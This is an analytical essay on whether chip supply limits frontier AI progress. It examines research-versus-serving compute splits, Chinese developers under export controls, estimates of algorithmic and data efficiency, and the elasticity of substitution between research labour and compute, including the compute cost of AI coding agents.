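Executives describe a shortage that goes well beyond serving. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company was "supply constrained" even while adding capacity, and OpenAI's Sam Altman named chips as the current bottleneck. Both have reasons to say this, since OpenAI raises money to buy compute and a shortage gives Google a respectable explanation for any revenue it fails to earn. Several frontier developers told Albergotti privately that they feared they had bought too little, having misjudged demand or failed to secure power, chips or data-centre leases in time. Their accounts are a little more persuasive because they were admitting a mistake, but the mistake they described was about demand from users.

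Albergotti thinks the shortage may help, because it forces companies to concentrate on their most promising projects. That could be true of product strategy, but it is less plausible for research. If a developer made faster progress with fewer chips, it could leave some of its chips idle, and no frontier developer does this. It is more plausible that researchers who are short of chips put more effort into methods that need fewer of them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the usual example.

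### Research or users

How a developer divides its chips is better evidence about research, because every chip researchers use could be earning money instead. Research and development took about 74% of OpenAI's spending on cloud compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that the share was roughly half in 2025.

It would be natural to conclude that users were starving OpenAI's researchers, but the total grew so fast that research gained too. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Applying each year's spending split to the year-end total gives

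research compute, end of 2024: 0.74 × 386,000 ≈ 285,000

research compute, end of 2025: 0.50 × 1,743,000 ≈ 870,000.

Research compute roughly tripled, while compute for users grew more than eightfold. If research had kept its 74% share, it would have had about 1.29 million H100-equivalents, about 420,000 more than it did. The difference is larger than OpenAI's whole fleet a year earlier. These figures give a fair but rough estimate of how much compute the shift toward users took from research, because the split is an average over each year and the fleet grew quickly during the year.

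Anthropic devoted a larger share of its computing power to research than OpenAI did. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a third fewer than OpenAI, but spent 60% of its compute budget on research and training. By the same calculation, its researchers had about 720,000, only 17% fewer than OpenAI's. A developer can make up for having fewer chips by serving fewer people, which may partly explain why Anthropic's customers ran into limits first. Google's figures are much vaguer. Epoch infers from a line in Alphabet's accounts that Google DeepMind used roughly a million H100-equivalents for research, at a much lower cost per chip than OpenAI pays.

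The split also supports an argument that compute limits research, which goes as follows. Let a developer divide its chips between research, R, and serving, S. If it chooses sensibly, it moves chips from one use to the other until an extra chip is worth the same in both:

value of one more chip in R = value of one more chip in S.

The developer turns away customers who would have paid for more service, so an extra chip for serving customers is worth something. An extra research chip must be worth at least as much, or the developer would have moved it to serving customers. A company that asks paying subscribers to come back at a quieter time is therefore unlikely to have more research chips than its staff can use.

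I find no way to avoid this conclusion entirely, but it is weaker than it looks.

The split reflects what executives believe research chips are worth, and they may be overpaying out of fear that a rival will release the next model first. "Research" also includes training models that will soon be products. And chips don't move freely between research and serving customers. Roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude on the services of Amazon and other cloud companies, and a developer may be unable to reassign such chips to its researchers. Given these caveats, the split gives moderate support to the claim about research, since the people with the best information act as though more experiments would help.

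The evidence gives much less support to the claim about training. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. OpenAI's research fleet was close to that size, so if the company chose not to do a bigger final run, it presumably expected to gain more from other research.

If a developer moves chips from research to serving users, it can run fewer experiments, which weakens its next model. Moving chips to research instead reduces revenue immediately. CNAS lists the remaining options as higher prices, smaller models or a worse product. These also reduce the revenue available for renting more chips, so a shortage in serving can become a shortage in research a year later, even if the developer doesn't take chips from its researchers at first.

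### Chinese developers under export controls

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese developers therefore have fewer chips for a reason unrelated to the quality of their research. The restrictions are the closest thing anyone has to a randomized experiment on whether chips limit progress.

Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger would have about 100,000. xAI had that many H100s running at its first Colossus site in September 2024, so by this measure China is about two years behind. The obstacle is chips rather than electricity, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia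 and its best ones do less work per watt.

Comparing two sites can mislead, because a developer may use many smaller ones. Chinese companies also hold Nvidia chips that they bought before the rules tightened, and they rent others abroad. CNAS considers smuggling serious enough to recommend that exported chips report their location. The gap in compute use is therefore probably smaller than the 7% figure implies, but outsiders don't know how much smaller.

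Chinese developers are much closer to their American rivals in models than in hardware. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. They were still some months behind in late 2026.

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a strong model trained with relatively little compute. DeepSeek reported training it in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with the export rules. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, and V3 did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. However, DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and such work accounted for most of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

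Leaders of Chinese AI companies say that a shortage of chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute just to meet delivery commitments. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Such remarks may be excuses or pleas for government support, though Liang's is hard to read as a pitch to investors, since he said he didn't need money. Lin's is the most direct testimony available that serving users can leave too little compute for research.

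DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on V3.2 reports that the model reasons nearly as well as the leading American models but has narrower knowledge of the world, which the paper attributes to less training compute. Differences between Chinese and American staff or funding can't easily explain why the model's knowledge lags more than its reasoning, since both are abilities of the same model. This makes the paper one of the few pieces of evidence that bear directly on the claim about training. However, the explanation is DeepSeek's own, and differences in training data could produce the same pattern.

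Both sides of the debate cite China's lag of a few months. Sceptics take it as proof that chips matter little, since Chinese developers have come this close with a small fraction of the chips. Supporters of export controls reply that China has excellent researchers, ample electricity and strong companies, yet has not once taken the lead since 2023.

The sceptics' reading has a serious flaw. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American developers that have more chips, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer chips. Published papers and released models show which ideas work, so a follower can skip the experiments that failed. More knowledge comes through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000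 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the accusation. But if the accusation is even roughly right, part of the computing behind the Chinese models was done in American data centres.

Followers need less compute than leaders, even without distillation. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which was the best guess in Epoch's newsletter, matching a seven-month-old model takes about a quarter of the original's compute. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute could then stay seven months behind indefinitely.

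A steady lag also means that both groups are improving at the same pace. This counts against the view that export controls alone have slowed Chinese progress. It also doesn't show that the leaders could manage with fewer chips, because the followers' pace may depend on what the leaders discover. If American developers lost most of their chips, Chinese developers would have nobody ahead of them to learn from.

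On balance, the Chinese case supports a limited version of each claim. Having few chips hasn't kept Chinese developers from building good models, but it has probably helped keep them from building the best ones, and Lin's account suggests that it reduces how much research they can do. The case can't show how fast the frontier itself would move with less compute. A better test would be whether the lag grows as the hardware gap widens, while American developers publish less and block distillation more effectively.

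### Many chips, weaker models

The ranking of AI developers by compute doesn't match their ranking by model quality, so chips alone don't determine progress. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably had the most compute at the end of 2025, though Google DeepMind was close behind or perhaps ahead. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, Meta's frontier lab about 1 million and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. The ranges for Meta and Anthropic overlap so much that Meta may have had more than Anthropic. Yet by May 2026 Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind both OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, and that Meta was still trying to catch up.

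In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about twice the compute used for GPT-4, and by the end of that year it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, and Meta never released the model. Meta responded by spending heavily on people. It paid $15 billion in a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and it recruited researchers from rivals, whom Mark Zuckerberg promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Meta's managers seem to have concluded that they lacked the right staff, though they evidently thought those staff would want a lot of chips.

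By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic had used half a year earlier, but it was renting a growing share of them to competitors. Its contracts with Anthropic and Google, together with a smaller one with the startup Reflection AI, bring in nearly $28 billion a year. The argument about research and users applies here in reverse, because SpaceX could have given these chips to its own researchers but chose to rent them out.

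None of this refutes the claim that compute is a binding constraint. Meta and Anthropic differ in staff, methods, data and management, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of chips. Timing also complicates the comparison because a model released in early 2026 reflects experiments from well before that, and Meta's frontier lab had only about a quarter as much compute at the end of 2024 as a year later.

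The compute-rich developers show that having the most chips does not guarantee having the best model, as people often assume. An extra chip is also worth very different amounts to different developers. Anthropic was willing to pay a high price for chips that SpaceX was willing to give up, much as a bakery with idle bakers would rent an oven from one with too few bakers to use it. A forecast based on the world's total stock of chips will therefore be incomplete, because the same chips can produce more progress after they change hands.

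## How far can better algorithms and data replace chips?

A developer that can't get more chips can try to use the ones it has more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, then two years from now 10,000 chips will be able to do what takes 90,000 today. If it falls tenfold a year, they will be able to do what takes a million today. Better methods don't require a new fab or power plant, and researchers can use them as soon as they learn them. On this argument, a chip shortage can delay a developer but can't hold it back for long.

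Some comparisons between models support this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from such comparisons that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points to nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73. By Byrnes' rough estimate, cheaper hardware explains a factor of six, which leaves a hundredfold saving over seven years, or a little under twofold a year.

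In both cases, though, developers matched an old result with less computing power. Frontier developers want new results, and the decline in computing power needed for old ones is an uncertain guide to how fast they can achieve them.

### Measuring the savings

The best-known estimate of algorithmic efficiency comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a version of the scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with separate terms for a model's size and its amount of training data. The fit treats a newer model as if it were larger, and had more data, than it really did:

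effective size = size × e^(gt)

effective data = data × e^(ht),

where t is the time of publication in years. The values of g and h that best matched the models' losses imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency improved slightly less than threefold a year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to about 14 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, but it takes this from a 2024 study and the range matches that interval, so it is probably the same estimate.

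This method assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms, which is clearly false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how the assumption can distort the result. Suppose a developer with unusually good algorithms uses less data because it doesn't need more to beat its rivals. Its model does well on little data, so the fit underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the field's improvement to the passage of time. In controlled experiments, the exponent that relates loss to data is about 0.37, but the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. If the experimental figure is right, the estimated growth rate is nine times too high, and the estimate of threefold growth a year would fall to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the bias could also go the other way if the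 developers with the best algorithms have the most data.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its main estimate is that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold across model families. Separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute requires knowing how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same. The paper infers this from only 12 of Meta's Llama models, which explains much of the uncertainty.

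### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates are for catching up, or reaching a capability that another model already has with less compute. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used scores on an index of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each of about a dozen score levels, Scher tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach it, and fitted a line to the decline between 2023 and 2025. The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average using weights that Scher chose by judgement came to 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

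Each line behind these figures rests on only two to eight models, and the lines fell by anything from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Ho and colleagues got a median of about tenfold from a similar exercise, with a range from twofold to 400-fold, and considered it unreliable. A critic of Scher's post suspected that two models known for using a lot of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. It seems safe to conclude little more than that catching up is faster than threefold a year.

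Alibaba's Qwen models show how quickly the compute needed for training can fall. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on benchmarks. At that rate, the saving would be about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model uses more compute to run, because it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. A developer short of chips would therefore use up some of the compute it saved in training with each request it served.

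Followers also benefit from distillation and from ideas that the leader has already tested. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Distillation can bring a small model close to the best existing one, but it doesn't help anyone build a better one. If the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP, a follower could use distillation to approach its performance with perhaps 10^24, but the leader couldn't use it to get more from the next 10^25.

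Advancing the frontier depends on how much more capability a developer can get from the largest budget it can assemble. This is much harder to measure because nobody used the old methods at that scale, so researchers have to estimate how well they would have done by extrapolating from smaller runs.

A single developer that is short of chips can therefore still progress quickly by catching up with others, as Chinese developers have done. If a shortage hit every developer at once, they could make only the slower kind of gain.

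### Improvements that need scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet Epoch AI notes that their algorithms don't look different enough to explain such a gap. One explanation is that a few of the changes were scale-dependent innovations, which add more efficiency the larger the training run.

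Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without well-known improvements to measure how much compute each one saved. Most of the individual changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold reduction, but together the changes achieved only 7.9-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

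They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the main design for language models before 2017, at a range of sizes. Once they had subtracted the floor, the Transformer's loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 and the LSTM's with 0.067. To match a Transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C^1.39.

The Transformer's advantage grows with compute (C) as C^0.39, so a tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower level that took more compute to reach.

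Chinchilla scaling, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, is the other large change whose benefit depends on scale. It corrected a mistake that followed from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 work, which had led developers to put too much of their compute into bigger models and too little into training on more data. The mistake wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a log scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

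Byrnes imagines that developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards, but kept building larger models. Efficiency measured against the LSTM would still appear to rise every year, because the same invention would yield larger gains in each larger run. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency rises 63% a year as compute grows when measured against the LSTM, but stays at a factor of two when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

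If compute stopped growing, developers would keep the gains they had but lose the part of measured progress that comes from applying old inventions at larger scale. They might also find new inventions more slowly, because a change that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small test. Small tests can also make ideas look better than they are. A researcher who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and then failed at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) also raises the opposite possibility, that today's compute budgets have opened up improvements nobody could have found with the old ones. Progress at constant compute could then be faster than history suggests.

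The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and the main results extrapolate across about five powers of ten. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. The finding that gains depend on scale is more secure than the 88% figure. Later work has also found that the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with scale, so the constant factor of two may be too low.

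Even if the history is right, the effect on current estimates may be small. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably compare new methods with last year's methods rather than with the LSTM. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3-fold. At the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the new ones, a gain of 2.5-fold. Freezing compute would therefore reduce the gain from new methods only modestly in this example. AI companies could resolve the question by publishing the real figures.

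### Better data

Better training data may explain more of the compute savings than better algorithms do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and the newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

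The 2019 training dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset draws on a far larger part of the web, and its makers used a trained filter to predict which text would improve a model.

An experiment at 10^19 FLOP is weak evidence about the frontier, where a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP uses 30 million times as much compute. A small model can't learn much, so careful selection of its training text helps it a lot. Patel and Han suggest that a large model may have enough spare capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a developer that has to repeat the same text dozens of times gets worse results than one with a larger, less filtered collection. Forethought cites research in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows and eventually disappears. But the experiment left out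 the human experts and synthetic data on which frontier developers now spend heavily, so it could instead understate how much better data helps them.

In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which it saw as another reason to think that data matters at the frontier. Better data can explain that improvement more easily than scale-dependent algorithms can, because those algorithms bring gains when compute grows.

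Data is an attractive substitute for a developer short of chips because the developer can buy it without needing a fab to make it. Getting good data still takes some chips, however, because synthetic data comes from running other models, often large ones, and researchers have to train test models to learn which data works. The supply of human text is also limited, and a developer can improve a fixed collection only so far.

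### What if the chips stopped coming?

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What counts as the same result | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, at 2023 training budgets | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss | Slightly under 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | A combined benchmark score | 6-fold |
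| Scher | A benchmark score, by the cheapest model to reach it | 16- to 60-fold |

The lower figures leave out reasoning training, which on some benchmarks improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The estimates of sixfold and above may include gains from training towards the tests, and Scher's also includes distilled models. None of these estimates covers the faster fall in pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain found in 2026. A rate between twofold and tenfold a year seems reasonable for the frontier, and threefold is a cautious choice for an example.

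If physical compute grows fourfold a year as well, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or only threefold once the supply of new chips stops and efficiency keeps improving at the same pace. On a log scale, the share of growth that the freeze removes is

log 4 / log 12 ≈ 56%.

The developer would need about 2.3 years to gain what it used to gain in one. After three years, its effective compute would have grown 27-fold instead of 1,728-fold.

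If efficiency itself depends on scale, the loss is greater:

| Efficiency gain per year before the freeze | Efficiency gain per year after it | Share of growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 56% |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 72% |
| 3-fold | 1.3-fold | 89% |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 38% |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 56% |

The 1.3-fold row uses the pace that Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply at 10^16 FLOP, which is probably too pessimistic for developers who train at vastly larger scales. But even the most favourable row loses more than a third of the growth. Better algorithms and data can replace much of the contribution from new chips, but on these figures they can't replace all of it unless efficiency gains speed up when new chips stop arriving.

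Efficiency might improve faster when developers can no longer buy more compute, because they have a stronger reason to look for savings. Lorica reports that Anthropic made a similar point about proposals to limit pretraining, saying that developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods. But reinforcement learning needs chips too, so it would help developers less in a chip shortage than under a limit on pretraining alone.

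A developer with a fixed number of chips could also keep enlarging its training runs for a while. Final runs use a small part of research compute, so it could make them several times larger by cutting other work. It could do this only once, and it would have fewer chips left for the experiments that lead to better methods.

### Why savings can increase demand for chips

If a baker learns to fit twice as many loaves in each oven, she can sell the same amount of bread with half the ovens. But if cheaper bread brings in enough new customers, she will want more ovens than before. Economists call this the rebound effect. For a company that serves AI models,

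chips needed = requests × chips per request.

Suppose a better method lets a company serve each request with a tenth of the chips. If customers then make five times as many requests, the company needs half as many chips as before, but if they make twenty times as many, it needs twice as many.

In 2026, efficiency gains seemed to raise demand for chips more than they reduced it. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates from five benchmarks that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If these savings had mainly replaced chips, the rental price of an old H100 should have kept falling, but it rose sharply. Lower AI prices don't fully explain the rise, because models also became able to do long tasks that customers previously couldn't buy at any price.

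The rebound is less certain in training. Under the scaling law with α = 0.05, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes the reduction in loss from one more chip about 11% smaller, because returns to computing power diminish. The extra chip becomes more valuable only if a small reduction in loss is worth more in a better model, for example because it lets the model finish a job that customers will pay for.

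Scale-dependent innovations raise the return on additional compute. Patel and Han argue that model research mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping big training runs stable and within memory limits. Improvements like these make chips more useful instead of replacing them. They also help a developer with many chips more than one with few, so a company short of chips can become more efficient every year and still fall further behind.

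## Can more research labour, human or AI, replace chips?

Better methods reduce the compute a developer needs, but finding them also takes compute. To test whether a new mixture of training data saves compute, a researcher has to train at least two models, one on the new mixture and one on the old, and compare them. Most ideas fail, so a single useful improvement may take dozens of runs. If chips for these runs are scarce, the shortage also limits how fast efficiency grows (probably twofold to tenfold a year at the frontier).

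Good researchers can learn as much from fewer experiments. They reject weak ideas before testing them, design tests that give a clear answer even on a small model, and catch bugs before they waste a week of computing. A developer short of chips could therefore hire more researchers, or use AI systems for research, and learn more from the chips it has. How much this helps depends on how easily labour can replace experiments.

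### The elasticity of substitution

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r).

Y is research output, the rate at which a developer finds improvements. K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and a is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution is s = 1/(1 − r), and a higher s means one input replaces the other more easily.

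Take a = 0.5 and start with K and L both equal to 1, so that Y is also 1. Now multiply labour by ten and add no chips. If s = 0.5, then r = −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8.

Infinite labour would only remove the second term, so output can never pass 2. If s = 2, then r = 0.5 and

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3,

and output keeps rising for as long as the developer adds labour.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
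|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on research output, but the ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. At 0.8 it is sixteen times the starting output, and at 0.9 it is more than 500 times. So even if compute eventually caps research, a very large speed-up could come first.

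People are interested in this number mainly because of a debate about a "software-only intelligence explosion". In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Progress then accelerates without any new chips. If s is well below 1, a shortage of experiments soon ends the acceleration.

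### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what developers buy. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will shift towards whichever input becomes cheaper, and a larger shift means that one input can more easily replace the other. If wages double relative to the price of compute, and the company ends up with four times as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

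The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company's headcount, wages, compute prices and training compute in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so on this evidence one can replace the other easily.

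Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Frontier models keep growing, and an experiment that tells researchers something about a frontier model may have to grow with them. So they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

E = x × research compute / training compute,

where x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the frontier size is informative enough, x is 1,000. With this version the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing at all without extra experiments.

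The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of computing and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Computing became cheaper relative to wages, but near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the frontier grew faster than the price of computing fell. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they were shifting spending towards the cheaper input, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes, but if experiments were getting more expensive, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

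Neither estimate deserves much confidence. If the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. The frontier version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments for the whole decade. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, where it can account for nearly all the variation and leave little for wages and prices to explain. The estimates support only a narrower finding, that whether research labour can replace chips depends heavily on how large a useful experiment has to be.

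### How large do experiments have to be?

Many experiments aren't large. If a developer spends as much compute on experiments as on its frontier run, and can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of that size, it can do a thousand of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that their estimate doesn't change if the ability to extrapolate from small runs to large ones stays constant. It would matter if AI systems doing research became better than people at predicting large runs from small ones, since the same chips would then yield more useful experiments every year. With GPT-4.5, many ideas worked at small scale and then failed at larger scale, which suggests that people still find such predictions hard.

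The history of AI research counts against a low elasticity of substitution between labour and raw compute. Suppose that a field's experiment compute grows a millionfold while its research labour grows a thousandfold, and that the elasticity, s, is 0.5. The formula then puts output at about 2,000 times its original level, with labour as almost the only constraint, and halving the number of chips would lower output by only 0.1%. Experiment compute has in fact grown far more than the number of researchers since AlexNet. Yet developers still give around half of their chips to research while turning paying customers away, which they would be unlikely to do if halving their research compute lowered output so little.

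People who think compute is a bottleneck can respond by counting near-frontier experiments instead of chips. Training runs have grown roughly as fast as experiment compute, or faster, so the number of these experiments has changed much less than the number of chips. On this count, a low elasticity no longer implies that developers own large amounts of useless hardware. But if training runs have grown faster than experiment compute, researchers can run fewer near-frontier experiments than they could ten years ago, and efficiency gains should have slowed. Estimates of efficiency growth show no obvious slowdown, though they are too rough to rule one out.

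Critics also consider a company with OpenAI's chips and a staff who did everything ten times more slowly. With s = 0.5, the formula implies that its research would proceed at 18% of the normal pace, while a staff ten times faster than the real one would raise the pace by only 80%. It would be odd if the benefits of thinking faster ran out at about the speed of the current staff. Companies tend to keep the number of people they hire in balance with the number of chips they rent, which partly explains the coincidence. Still, it is hard to believe that far better researchers would find so little to improve in the choice and design of experiments.

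Some delays have nothing to do with the number of chips. Researchers who can analyse results faster still have to wait for a three-month training run to finish, and if each experiment depends on the one before, faster thinking only shortens the gaps between them.

An elasticity somewhat below 1 seems to fit these arguments best. At that value, more labour could multiply research output several times over on a fixed stock of chips before output reached a ceiling. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured the elasticity well, and values of 0.5 and 1 are both still defensible.

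### AI researchers need chips too

A human researcher uses chips only for experiments. An AI researcher also needs them to think. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as

L = H + A × K_inf / c,

where H is human labour, A is algorithmic efficiency, K_inf is the compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the compute that one of them requires. A developer with a fixed number of chips has to take K_inf from something else, and if it takes it from experiments, it gains labour by giving up the other input.

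The gain from AI labour depends heavily on the elasticity, s. Suppose a developer starts with one unit of human labour and one unit of research compute, which could supply ten units of AI labour if all of it ran AI researchers. If s = 0.5, the developer does best by moving about 16% of the chips to AI researchers, which raises output by 27%. If s = 2, it does best by moving 90% of them, which triples output. If AI labour becomes ten times more efficient, output rises to 67% above the human-only level when s = 0.5, and to about 25 times that level when s = 2.

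OpenAI has published some evidence on what AI labour costs. Emberson's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. The median researcher had hardly used agents at the start of the year. By September, the heaviest users were using more than $7,000 of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts top researchers' bills in November at up to $23,000 a day, though the two figures may not describe the same group.

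At $7,000 per working day, a researcher's agents would cost about $1.75 million a year. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day, $7,000 would rent about 117 of them for a day. The agents would use fewer chips than that because OpenAI's list prices include a margin. If serving the tokens costs a tenth of the list price, they would use about 12. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who all used agents this heavily, the agents would occupy between 23,000 and 230,000 H100s, or 3% to 27% of the roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025.

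Most researchers use agents much less than that, so AI labour probably still used only a small share of OpenAI's research chips in autumn 2026. But a use that takes 3% of a fleet and doubles every month would outgrow the whole fleet in less than six months. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, an online commentary on the evidence for faster AI progress, expects only a few more doublings before the spending becomes untenable, although developers could delay this for some months by making agents use fewer tokens.

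Agents also create demand for experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers wrote code faster and ran more experiments as they used agents more. If agents mainly replaced experiments, researchers would probably run fewer of them. The paper also says that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with coding speed or the number of experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

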